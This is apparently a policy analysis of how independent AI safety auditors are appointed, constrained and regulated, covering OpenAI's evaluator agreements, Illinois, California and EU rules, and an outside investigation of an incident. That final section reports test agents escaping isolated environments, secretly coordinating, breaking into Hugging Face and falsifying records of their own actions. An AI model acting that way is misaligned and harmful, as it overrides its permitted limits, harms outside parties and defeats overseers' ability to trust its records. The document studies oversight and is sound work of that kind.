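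A legal right of access would make the auditor even less dependent. But Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that companies tend to do the minimum when an assessment is only a legal duty, and that assessors then find it harder to persuade them to make deeper changes. This is a drawback if the aim is to advise a company. It matters less in an audit for outsiders, who can use an accurate report even if the company's managers resent it.

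### Who approves the text

METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol begins by warning readers that METR had signed a confidentiality agreement and that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to review and approve the post before publication. In a footnote, METR says that both sides informally understood the review as a check for confidential information, and that METR changed none of its conclusions, takeaways or tone because of the review. But METR also says that OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that rested on non-public information, and that the public should therefore not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

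METR disclosed this weak term well, but readers still need to apply the warning to particular findings. METR wrote that the model's open misbehaviour was in one way reassuring, because OpenAI had caught it and would probably also catch worse tendencies. That conclusion relied partly on OpenAI's descriptions of internal incidents. If METR had instead concluded that OpenAI's monitoring was poor, OpenAI could have blocked that conclusion, leaving readers with a reassuring version or nothing. METR may well be right, and nothing suggests that it would have accepted such a block quietly.

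Excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025 from its agreements with outside assessors show how broad this power can be. One agreement requires the assessor to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing its research. It also treats the outputs of unreleased models as confidential, along with any work the assessor produces by using them, so a finding about an unreleased model is confidential as soon as the assessor makes it. The terms of the agreement are confidential too, so an assessor could need permission to tell readers what it had agreed to.

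OpenAI says that it reviews publications for confidentiality and accuracy. Both are legitimate reasons to read a draft, but neither requires a veto. To ensure accuracy, an auditor can send the auditee a draft, correct mistakes and publish any remaining disagreement. To protect confidential information, the auditee needs only the right to remove specific details, with each removal marked in the text. The power to approve the whole text also lets the auditee bargain over the findings. For example, OpenAI's communications staff could accept a harsh paragraph in exchange for a softer summary, and readers would not know.

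### The September pledges

Evaluators used to test a model mainly in the last days before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught recent incidents, including the breach of Hugging Face, because the problems arose earlier in development. A dangerous model could cause harm while only the developer's staff were using it, and much of the risk depends on the monitoring and procedures around it. Apollo therefore wants evaluators inside the company with employee-level access. It hoped to do this work itself, so it had an interest in the conclusion, but the argument about timing is sound, because testing a finished model cannot show what earlier versions did.

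In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in his company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded on 12 September by promising that evaluators would have "employee-like access" at OpenAI too. Ten days later, OpenAI published four areas it wanted outside assessors to examine and seven principles for their work. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the principles include time for a developer to fix a problem before the assessor publishes it.

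In October, METR described what it would want from an assessment of alignment, or whether a model pursues the aims its developers intend. It proposed a broad survey of misaligned behaviour and asked to analyse a developer's internal incidents. Mother Jones quotes METR as ideally wanting access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have". That would include the code that trains the models.

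That month, Anthropic gave METR employee-level access and the right to publish. Its other evaluators have narrower terms, so the METR agreement is not typical.

### The October dismissals

While OpenAI was negotiating with its assessors, it dismissed three employees who worked on safety. A spokesperson told CNBC that the three had violated "our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed OpenAI had dismissed them because of how they communicated with third-party evaluators. Korbak had been the technical contact for two of the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face incident.

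Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. In a statement quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, he also recalled seeing auditors bargain with OpenAI over small improvements in access. He had asked colleagues why these talks were happening when Altman had already promised employee-like access.

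OpenAI disputed this account of the dismissals. It said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors, was still committed to embedding them, and considered working closely with independent safety organisations a core part of its safety work.

The two accounts may overlap. An employee can break a real confidentiality rule by sending a document to an evaluator, and the company can enforce that rule more eagerly because the document embarrasses it. To tell whether this happened, an outsider would need to know what the three people shared, whether anyone had authorised it, and how OpenAI had treated similar breaches that did not involve evaluators. Both sides have a motive to favour their own account, since people who have lost their jobs would rather be seen as candid than careless, and OpenAI needs the public to believe that its assessors will be told the truth.

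The dismissals may affect later audits even if OpenAI was entirely right. An engineer who has watched three colleagues leave may decide it is safer to give evaluators short answers. The remedy is a written rule, issued to all staff before the audit begins, that lists what they may tell the auditors and protects them from punishment for doing so. Koivula and Tlaie also call for a protected channel for assessors to report interference, and for penalties for companies that retaliate.

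### OpenAI's November terms

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's promise of "deep access" to internal models and systems, including source code, training data and discussions with the researchers responsible. The table summarises the terms, which differ a good deal between the four firms.

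| Assessor | Subject | What OpenAI decides | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research, for four months | Whether models secretly undermine human control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Which employees Apollo can interview; what to withhold or redact | Two reports, including an account of the limits |
| Transluce, for six weeks | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Which Transluce staff take part; requests for more access; redactions | One report, on released models only |
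| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The run, with access and resources by agreement | Findings after redaction |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging models during training | Scope and access, by agreement | Some findings, though the main readers are OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo can see relevant code, data and training results, and can question unfinished versions of models. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of technical feasibility, security or intellectual property, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo may report the refusal.

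OpenAI approves in advance which employees Apollo may talk to. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An engineer who wanted to report a problem discreetly would therefore have to let her employer know. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more employees.

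Transluce's terms are the best documented. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and desks. Transluce has editorial control, except that OpenAI can request redactions and Transluce may not publish results from models used only inside OpenAI. Transluce will publish a list of the access it requested and what OpenAI declined. It can appeal refusals, first to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the unredacted findings.

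METR can set its own priorities, but only within one training run. OpenAI acknowledges that this is less than METR had proposed. The two have preliminarily agreed on a second assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitoring, but they have not yet settled its scope.

Goodfire studies what happens inside a model as it computes an answer, and its work for OpenAI looks more like consultancy than audit. Thezvi relays a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests that Goodfire's owners value their independence or expect the company to be worth more later. Readers of Goodfire's findings about OpenAI should still know about OpenAI's recent interest in buying it.

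Apollo has a milder version of this difficulty. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) presents the project as a continuation of earlier joint work, in which Apollo and OpenAI tested training methods meant to stop models from scheming. If OpenAI now uses those methods, Apollo will partly be judging training that it helped to study. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* cover disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods. These rules address assessors' ties but don't limit OpenAI's own powers over access and redaction.

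Nobody outside OpenAI seems to think these terms amount to employee-like access. Transluce states that its own access is not comparable. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read Slack, where employees message one another. Korbak said that Altman had overpromised and that OpenAI wanted to walk the promise back quietly. Mother Jones was also critical, although its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.

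Thezvi welcomed the projects as useful research but noted that none of the four checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. That would be the main task of an audit as Brundage and colleagues use the term. By that standard, the four projects OpenAI has agreed to are evaluations rather than audits.

EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that relations between OpenAI and Apollo had soured by early December. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". It is unclear whether OpenAI had cut back what it agreed to in November or the two sides had understood the agreement differently. Either way, Apollo could complain publicly because it had secured the right to describe the limits on its work. A contract with secret terms might have required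 it to stay silent.

### Security, secrets and other reasons for limits

Developers have good reasons to restrict outsiders. A thief who copied an unreleased model could misuse or sell it, and every extra person with access is another possible leak. Competitors would pay well for details of how a company trains its models. METR considers it very reasonable for developers to check reports for sensitive intellectual property. But an auditee could give the same reasons for hiding a failure, so an appointing body has to check whether each restriction fits the reason given for it.

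Security concerns justify background checks, work on the developer's premises and a ban on copying files to outside computers. They are a much weaker reason for the developer to choose which employees an assessor may interview. If an assessor has passed the checks and can already read the training data, asking an engineer about her concerns does not make the model easier to steal. Access to Slack is a harder case because its messages also cover lawsuits, salaries and people's private lives. A developer could open only the channels that its safety and training teams use, and log every search.

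Approval of the assessor's staff needs similar care. OpenAI can screen Transluce's staff for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. A developer should be able to refuse someone who has leaked secrets. But if it can also decide what counts as a conflict, it could turn away its best-informed critic. It should have to explain any refusal in writing to the appointing body, which can then judge the reason.

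Trade secrets justify removing details of how a model works, but seldom justify hiding how it behaves. If an assessor reported that a model had tried to switch off its monitor in 3 of 100 trials, a competitor would learn almost nothing about how to build that model. The ban on publishing Transluce's results from internal-only models would suppress such a finding anyway, because it applies whether or not the results contain a trade secret. The ban also covers the stage of development that Apollo considers especially dangerous.

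Delaying publication so that a developer can fix a weakness makes sense when strangers could exploit it, such as a prompt that gets a model to explain how to attack a power station. Software researchers commonly give companies about 90 days. A delay has little purpose if the finding is that managers ignored their own release policy, since attackers can't use that information. Any delay should also have a fixed end, or a developer can keep a finding private by never finishing the repair.

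OpenAI's remaining defence is that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. A cautious start is defensible, especially for a company that has just had serious security failures. But a month earlier Anthropic, which has similar secrets, gave METR wider access and a stronger right to publish, so OpenAI's limits are at least partly a choice.

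Outsiders cannot tell whether a redaction hides a trade secret or something embarrassing. It helps that Transluce has the right to report what OpenAI declined, but its appeals end with a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. A better referee would be someone the developer neither employs nor appoints, who could read the full text under the same security rules and state publicly whether each redaction was justified.

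## What laws and standards require of AI auditors

OpenAI and Anthropic could offer their evaluators very different terms because no law set those terms. In 2026 Illinois and California passed laws on AI auditors, and the European Union adopted rules for the experts who evaluate AI models on its behalf. Evaluators and developers have also written their own standards. An appointing body needs to know what these texts require regarding an auditor's past jobs, future jobs, shares and payment, who appoints the auditor, and which conflicts the auditor must disclose.

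### Illinois requires an audit

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies most strictly to companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. From 2028, each must hire an outside party every year to check its compliance with the Act's main section, which requires it to publish and follow a safety framework. The auditor will therefore have to examine whether the developer follows its own framework, a question that OpenAI's November agreements with its assessors do not cover. California and New York also require large developers to publish frameworks, but their frontier AI laws do not require an independent audit, according to the law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026).

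Under the Illinois Act, a developer chooses and pays its own auditor. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the audit's results. The Act does not define "financial interest". An audit firm that owns shares in the developer clearly has one. It is less clear whether promoting Anthropic's tools to clients gives Accenture a financial interest in Anthropic, or whether free computing credits from a developer would give METR one in that developer.

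The ban covers the auditor that the developer hires, which will usually be an organisation. The Act relies on disclosure for the people on the team. The audit report must list everyone who took part, state any conflicts of interest they have, and describe how the organisation manages such conflicts. The lead auditor must sign the report. The Act does not prevent the developer's recent employees from joining the audit team, or team members from taking a job with the developer when the audit ends.

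The developer must publish the report within 30 days of receiving it, but may first redact it to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. Readers should therefore learn about the team's conflicts, but from a version that the developer may have redacted.

The auditor has a right to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, though the developer may restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read documents on its premises. This access is less useful if staff are afraid to explain the materials. The Act protects safety staff who report serious dangers or violations to state or federal authorities, to their managers, or to colleagues with the authority to investigate. It does not mention reports to the auditor. After the October dismissals at OpenAI,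 an engineer might reasonably report a danger to the attorney general but not mention it when the auditor interviews her.

It is also unclear who will do these audits. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, argue that accounting firms know how to check a company against a set of controls but still have to build knowledge of frontier models into their methods. AI evaluators have that knowledge, but they test models and do not certify compliance. The writers add that many evaluators have research relationships with developers, and claim that the Act forbids these relationships. That claim goes further than the Act's text, because a joint research project is not necessarily a financial interest. Both writers help run an AI assurance company, so they would benefit if the profession they call for were created.

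### California regulates the auditors

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on AI auditors, CIO Dive reported, and both became law on 9 September 2026. The first, *AB 1405* (2026, text published by CalMatters), requires anyone who sells or carries out an audit of an AI system's compliance with state law from January 2029 to register first with the state's Government Operations Agency.

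Unlike the Illinois Act, AB 1405 has a fixed bar on former employees. A registered auditor may not assign someone to an audit if, during the previous twelve months, the auditee employed that person in a job with material responsibility for, or material participation in, the subject of the audit. This would exclude a recently departed head of security from a security audit, but not a programmer who had worked on payroll. A separate rule prohibits auditors from evaluating systems or controls that they materially designed or operated for the auditee. This rule has no time limit, so it still applies to work that remains in use after the twelve months.

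People carrying out an audit may not seek, negotiate or accept a job with the auditee while they are taking part, but they may apply the day after they finish. An auditor who hopes for such a job therefore has the same reason to please the auditee as she would without the rule, as long as she is willing to wait a few weeks to apply.

AB 1405 requires an auditor to refuse any audit in which it has a financial, business, employment or other interest "that would reasonably be expected to impair" its independence or objectivity. The bill has no specific rule on shares, but this test, which resembles the Yellow Book's, is broad enough to cover a close friendship or shares in a rival. Reasonable pay for the audit does not by itself count as such an interest. Unlike the Illinois Act, AB 1405 does not expressly forbid payment that depends on the audit's result, although such a fee would probably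 fail the general test.

The disclosure rules in AB 1405 are weak. The auditor's report to the auditee must describe any gaps in evidence or access, but does not have to list the team's conflicts. AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish the report. The public registry will show each auditor's services and procedures, but auditors do not have to declare their staff's shares or former jobs to register.

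Earlier drafts were stricter. According to the bill summaries CalMatters preserves, one version would have barred auditors from accepting a job with the auditee for twelve months after the audit, and excluded anyone who had held any job with the auditee in the twelve months before it. Legislators had a good reason to narrow the rule on past jobs, since the field is small and some past jobs are harmless. The change to the rule on future jobs is harder to defend, because a one-year wait would not have reduced the number of auditors.

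Licensed accountants and their firms can follow their own profession's independence standards instead of those in AB 1405. A safety researcher who left a developer for one of the large accounting firms would then be subject to the accountants' rules and not the twelve-month bar.

The second law, described in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), creates a status called "independent verification organization" for auditors with proven expertise in AI risk. The Government Operations Agency must publish the criteria by January 2028. The agency must consider whether applicants manage their conflicts of interest and are free from the control of the companies they assess. These organisations may charge market rates but may not let payment depend on the results. Each year, they must report changes to their funding and governance that affect their independence. SB 813 sets no rules about their staff's past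 jobs, future jobs or shares, though the agency could add some.

SB 813 does not require any developer to undergo an audit. If someone sues a developer over harm caused by its AI, the court may treat an audit under the new standards as relevant but not conclusive evidence. An early draft would have given certified developers a presumption in such lawsuits that they had taken reasonable care. Developers would then have had a strong reason to look for a lenient certifier, as banks once did with credit rating agencies.

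Illinois requires an audit but has no rule about former employees, while California has such a rule, in AB 1405, but has not required frontier developers to have their safety audited. AB 1405 also seems to apply only to audits under California law, because auditors must list the California laws they work under when they register. An auditor who examines a San Francisco company under the Illinois Act may therefore not have to follow AB 1405.

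### The European Union appoints its own experts

The EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose AI models itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The detailed rules are in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

Here the Commission selects the evaluators through an open call, a standing list or public procurement, and the developer has no part in the choice. The Commission can also appoint members of its scientific panel directly. According to the European Commission, the panel has 60 experts, who serve renewable two-year terms and must remain independent of any AI provider.

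When the Commission judges an expert's independence, it must consider any ownership, management, staff or resources that the expert shares with a provider. It must also consider contracts with the developer under evaluation, or with any other AI provider, over at least the previous twelve months. An evaluator would therefore also have to explain recent work for a competitor. None of these factors automatically excludes an expert. The expert must file a declaration of interest and stay independent throughout the appointment. The articles on experts set no rule about pay or about later jobs with the developer.

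A developer that distrusts an expert can send the Commission a reasoned objection. The Commission may end the appointment on that basis only if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert does not meet the legal criteria. This standard should prevent a company from removing a well-informed critic with vague complaints. OpenAI's agreement with Transluce, by comparison, lets the company itself screen the assessor's staff for conflicts.

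The experts could also see more than OpenAI's assessors do. The Commission can demand every level of access that the developer's own employees have and require the developer to switch off logging that would show what the evaluators were doing. But these powers apply only when the Commission decides to evaluate a model, so they do not provide a regular audit of every large developer.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary code that developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. It covers evaluators whom the Commission does not appoint, and Koivula and Tlaie note that it calls for independent assessment in some situations. According to the European Commission, its AI Office has been working with experts on requirements for these evaluators. The Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports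 on a workshop about them. This work is separate from the rules for the Commission's own experts. A customer who reads that an external evaluator tested a model under the Code should not assume that the Commission chose the evaluator or considered its contracts.

### Standards without legal force

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, published an open letter on 18 September about evaluators who work inside AI developers. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) calls for evaluators to keep full editorial control and to disclose and mitigate conflicts of interest. Under these conditions, no frontier developer should own or govern an evaluator, and evaluators should have no "other significant commercial business" with the companies and accept no payment that depends on their findings. Accenture would probably fail the condition on other business at Anthropic,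 whether or not its work there amounts to a financial interest under the Illinois Act.

The letter is less exact about individuals. It bars a developer from owning the evaluator, but shares in the developer held by the evaluator's staff fall under the general duty to disclose and mitigate conflicts. An evaluator could meet that duty by recusing a shareholder from the project, or might argue that a one-line disclosure in the report was enough.

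The Forum also has a longer standard, AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. In a severe critique, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. He also objects that the standard requires evaluators to disclose a competitor's ownership but doesn't expressly bar a competitor from controlling them, and that it lets donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

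Bak-Coleman uses an invented case to show how bad the result could be. A founder gives his shares in an AI company to his sister, leaves, and starts an evaluator with money from the charity of their father, who was the company's first investor. During the evaluation, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary, with as much equity as he gave up. He also worries that he won't be invited back if his report is harsh, and he writes a favourable one.

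Few real evaluators would have all these ties at once, but each tie is plausible. Some are hard for any standard to address. For example, the Forum cannot make a developer invite a critical evaluator back. Recent employment is much easier to check, and California's legislators wrote a rule on it. If Bak-Coleman is right about AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard is weaker on recent employment than AB 1405.

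*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) also objects to who wrote the standard, tracing links between the Forum's members, their funders and the AI industry. One METR board member was a founding adviser to Transluce, and the chief executive of another organisation, Guidelight, once advised OpenAI on policy and ethics. NPR identifies the Forum's chair as Transluce's head of governance. These people know how evaluators work and where developers obstruct them, which is useful when writing a standard. They would also be bound by any strict rule they wrote, much as American accountants once were when they reviewed one another.

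The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry body, describes how its members use outside assessors. It supports such assessments "where appropriate" and lists "methodological independence" among the things they may add. That phrase describes an assessor's methods more than her ties to the developer. A former employee who still owns many shares in the company could bring methodological independence by designing entirely new tests for its model, but readers would still have reason to doubt her conclusions.

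In September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord. According to NPR, they pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices. The pledge is voluntary, so a company that chose a friendly auditor might embarrass itself but would not break a law by falling short of the accord.

### The main differences

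The table compares the four laws and the Evaluator Forum's letter on the six points. "No rule" means a text has no specific requirement, though a general duty of independence may still apply.

| Point | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1405 | California SB 813 | EU rules for appointed experts | Evaluator Forum's letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past employment | No rule | Twelve-month bar if the job involved the subject of the audit | No rule | Commission weighs contracts from at least the past twelve months | Disclose and mitigate conflicts |
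| Future employment | No rule | No seeking or accepting a job during the audit | No rule | No rule | Disclose and mitigate conflicts |
| Equity | Barred for the auditor hired; team members' conflicts reported | Barred if likely to impair independence | Auditor must manage financial conflicts | Commission weighs shared ownership | Developers may not own evaluators; staff shares disclosed and mitigated |
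| Payment | From the developer; not tied to results | Reasonable pay allowed | Market rate; not tied to results | No rule | Not tied to findings |
| Who appoints | Developer | No rule | No rule; state designates qualified organisations | Commission | Developer |
| Disclosure | Conflicts stated in a report published with redactions | No duty to list conflicts | Yearly report on changes in funding and governance | Declaration of interest to the Commission | Conflicts, methods, access and terms |

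The laws bind different parties. The Illinois Act puts its duties on the developer, which must hire a suitable auditor, while AB 1405 regulates the auditor directly. The EU rules require the Commission to check the expert and the developer to provide access. SB 813 binds only organisations that want the state's designation.

The most serious weakness in several of these texts is that they deal with organisations more carefully than with people. In financial audit, an accounting firm could plausibly own shares in a client. METR and similar nonprofits are unlikely to own shares in OpenAI, but former OpenAI staff who work for them might. A ban on the organisation's financial interests would not cover those shares. AB 1405 comes closest to dealing with the individual auditor, but even its general test refers to "the auditor", which covers both people and firms.

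Most of the texts also rely on disclosure or judgement rather than fixed bans. That is reasonable when the Commission makes the judgement, because it has no financial stake in the audit and no reason to want a favourable result. In Illinois, the developer and its auditor will decide how to handle a conflict, and the public will learn of it only after the audit is over. The Illinois Act also lets the developer choose and pay its auditor, an arrangement that failed in Gujarat's factories.

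An appointing body can write the better rules into its terms of engagement without waiting until 2028 or 2029. These are the twelve-month bar from AB 1405, the published list of conflicts from Illinois, and the EU's scrutiny of contracts with competitors.

### One researcher under each rule

Suppose a researcher left a developer six months ago. She helped write its safety framework, and she still owns shares in the company she can't sell. An evaluator with no stake in the developer has hired her and wants her to lead an audit of whether the developer followed that framework.

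In Illinois, an auditor with a financial interest in the developer might be able to lead the audit. The ban on financial interests would clearly exclude her if she worked alone, because the developer would then be hiring her directly. If she worked for an audit organisation, she could argue that the ban applies only to the organisation. The audit report would have to state her conflict, and she could then sign it as lead auditor.

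A court might read the Illinois Act more strictly. The Act calls the audit "independent" and requires the auditor to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but it doesn't name any. Under the Yellow Book, both her shares and her recent work on the framework would count as threats to her independence. If a court applied standards like these, she probably could not lead the audit.

AB 1405 would exclude her for at least six more months because her old job involved the subject of the audit. Even after that, the state could treat her shares as an interest likely to impair her independence, and the rule against auditing one's own work might permanently bar her from auditing the framework. If she had done unrelated research at the developer, the twelve-month bar would not apply, and the decision would depend mostly on her shares. A $500 stake might pass, but one that made up most of her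 savings should not.

SB 813 has no rule that would exclude her personally. A verification organisation could appoint her to lead a voluntary risk assessment if this was allowed by its own conflict policy and by criteria that California has not yet published. If she were auditing compliance with California law, AB 1405 would also apply.

The Commission would almost certainly reject her, because her employment contract falls within the past twelve months and she owns part of the developer. Neither automatically excludes her under the regulation, but it would be very hard to describe her as independent of any provider.

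The Evaluator Forum's letter would require her organisation to disclose and mitigate her conflict, which should mean appointing someone else as lead. Apollo Research's own norms would require her to recuse herself because she owns shares. If Bak-Coleman has read AEF-1 correctly, its employment check would not flag her previous job.

She would therefore face the fewest clear obstacles in Illinois, the one state that will require the audit. None of these texts prevents the team from interviewing her as a witness.

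### Who would enforce the rules

The Illinois General Assembly gave the attorney general sole power to sue for civil penalties over missing or inadequate audits. A developer that fails to have an independent audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For a company with revenue of $500 million, the smallest the audit duty covers, the first penalty is at most 0.2 per cent of annual revenue. The Act sets no penalty for an auditor who conceals a conflict, though fraud laws might apply.

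The attorney general may also struggle to discover such a conflict, because the state receives a redacted copy of the audit report and has no general right under the Act to the auditor's working papers. Any working papers that do reach the state are exempt from the Illinois Freedom of Information Act, so a journalist who suspected that the lead auditor was a front for a subcontractor with a conflict of interest could not use that law to obtain them.

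California's AB 1405 will let any person report a registered auditor's misconduct to the Government Operations Agency. The agency may investigate, remove the auditor from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general. It must first give the auditor notice and a chance to correct the fault or contest the removal. Removal would be a severe punishment, because only registered auditors may do this work. AB 1405 also protects an auditor's employees if they report violations. This could matter a great deal, because a colleague is more likely than a stranger to know that the lead auditor has been discussing a job with the auditee.

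The California Board of Accountancy investigates complaints about accountants under its existing powers. Two auditors who broke the same rule could therefore face different investigators. The agency can suspend or end a verification organisation's designation under SB 813, but it has until January 2028 to write the procedures.

Because the European Commission appoints the expert, it can end the appointment without suing anyone if a change in circumstances seriously calls the expert's independence into doubt. The Evaluator Forum's letter, the Frontier Model Forum's report and the White House accord depend for enforcement on the reputation of those who adopt them.

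A federal law could replace part of this patchwork. Illinois will let a developer comply with designated federal rules instead of the state's, but only if the federal rules require independent third-party audits with conditions substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. A federal rule that only required developers to publish their own safety assessments would not qualify.

### An overseer for the auditors

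None of the American laws creates a body that regularly inspects auditors' work. California's agency may investigate an auditor when someone complains, but a tie known only to the team will produce no complaint. Malackowski and Malackowski point out that Illinois has no licence, registry or board to admit or discipline AI auditors. They want an assurance profession with independence standards, accreditation, peer review and a way to hold auditors responsible when their judgement proves wrong. They compare the situation with the aftermath of the 1929 crash, when Congress decided who was qualified to examine companies rather than which companies were sound.

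California came close to creating a body with some of these powers. A draft of SB 813, preserved by CalMatters, would have set up a California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission to develop standards for AI auditors' assessments and procedures for suspending or ending their registration. Legislators dropped the commission and gave a narrower task to the existing agency, which will write criteria for verification organisations. The agency must consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers will know which tests are practical, but their employers have an interest in criteria that are easy to meet.

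Deloitte's clean opinion on Arthur Andersen is a reason not to rely on the peer review that Malackowski and Malackowski include in their plan. An AI equivalent of the PCAOB would employ its own inspectors, select some finished audits without warning, and reopen the working papers. The inspectors would check whether the team had declared its ties, who had actually drafted the conclusions, and whether a second examination of the same evidence supported those conclusions. AB 1405 already requires auditors to keep the documents behind their results for ten years, so the evidence should exist in California.

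A separate body to oversee auditors may have too little work, since Illinois requires one audit a year from each large developer and few companies train models of that size. It would also compete with developers and evaluators for the same scarce experts. A small unit within an existing agency could address both problems by inspecting two or three audits a year and hiring specialists for each. Illinois already charges large developers a share of the cost of administering its Act, and a similar charge could pay for the inspections without letting any developer choose the inspector.

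The unit's own staff would also need independence rules, as the PCAOB's leaks to KPMG showed. Inspectors of AI audits could be tempted by jobs at the audit firms or at the developers whose systems they audit, so banning job talks only during each inspection would not be enough. A better start would be to make inspectors wait a year before joining either, and not to tell them which audits they will reopen until shortly before they begin.

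## Judging a real case: the outside investigation of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks escaped from their isolated environments and broke into Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents that should have worked separately had found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI invited three outside researchers to investigate, although no law required it to. They published their report on 26 August, and critics soon disputed whether the investigation should be called independent.

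### The terms

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) sets out the investigation's terms in unusual detail. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR. Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, took part as a METR contractor. The three spent six days at OpenAI's offices and spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers.

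The investigators agreed on seven questions with OpenAI on 29 July: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they collaborated, and whether the test contributed to their behaviour. The first six resemble questions that METR had published in a proposal the day before. OpenAI asked for the seventh.

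OpenAI also chose the dates the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July. It told the investigators that a model first gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's internal systems on 26 June, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face happened on 13 July. Hugging Face's account supports the end date, but checking the start date was outside the investigators' remit. Nearly all the records they read came from 7 July or later, so critics who describe a one-week investigation are right in practice. Fortune (2026) reported the scope as 7 to 13 July.

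About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that the investigators could not use. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted this model after the incident, and that its own researchers could not access it either. The other agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released to the public.

METR took no fee, but the team used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. It also commented on drafts, and in response the investigators made corrections and changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone.

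### Three visits

The investigators made three visits, but the original plan allowed only the first, which lasted two days. They began with about 80 transcripts, each a record of one agent's actions and written reasoning, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They asked for more and got about 200, along with a full copy of the agents' main message board, which arrived late on the last day. They wrote in their first draft that they couldn't draw confident conclusions.

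On 3 August the investigators sent OpenAI a proposal for a broader set of records, but offered to proceed without those records if they could describe the gaps. OpenAI chose this quicker option and invited the investigators back to work on the records they already had.

During the second visit, the investigators tested how much was missing from the transcripts. They picked 100 messages at random from the board, found that 15 concerned the attack, and looked for the agents that had written them. Only three of those agents appeared in the transcripts. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample, estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30 per cent of the agents' activity, and collected a much larger set of transcripts.

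| Visit | Transcripts available by the end | Estimated share of the agents' activity |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 285 | Unknown at the time |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | Roughly 30% |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | A little over 90% |

With the larger set, the team traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that produced them, and six more to a probable author. Financial auditors run a similar test when they pick delivery notes at random and look for the matching sales in the accounts. The investigators concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95 per cent of the activity on the board. That is slightly too confident, because one failure in 100 is also consistent with a true share of about 95 per cent. The test also can't detect activity missing from both the board and the transcripts, which OpenAI supplied.

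Still, this was good auditing. A less expert team might have accepted the first 285 transcripts as complete. On the third visit, the investigators also made one of the report's main findings, that some agents had falsified parts of the records of their own actions. But they had no right to return. If OpenAI had not invited them back, they would have had to publish without that finding or not publish at all.

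### Footnote 5

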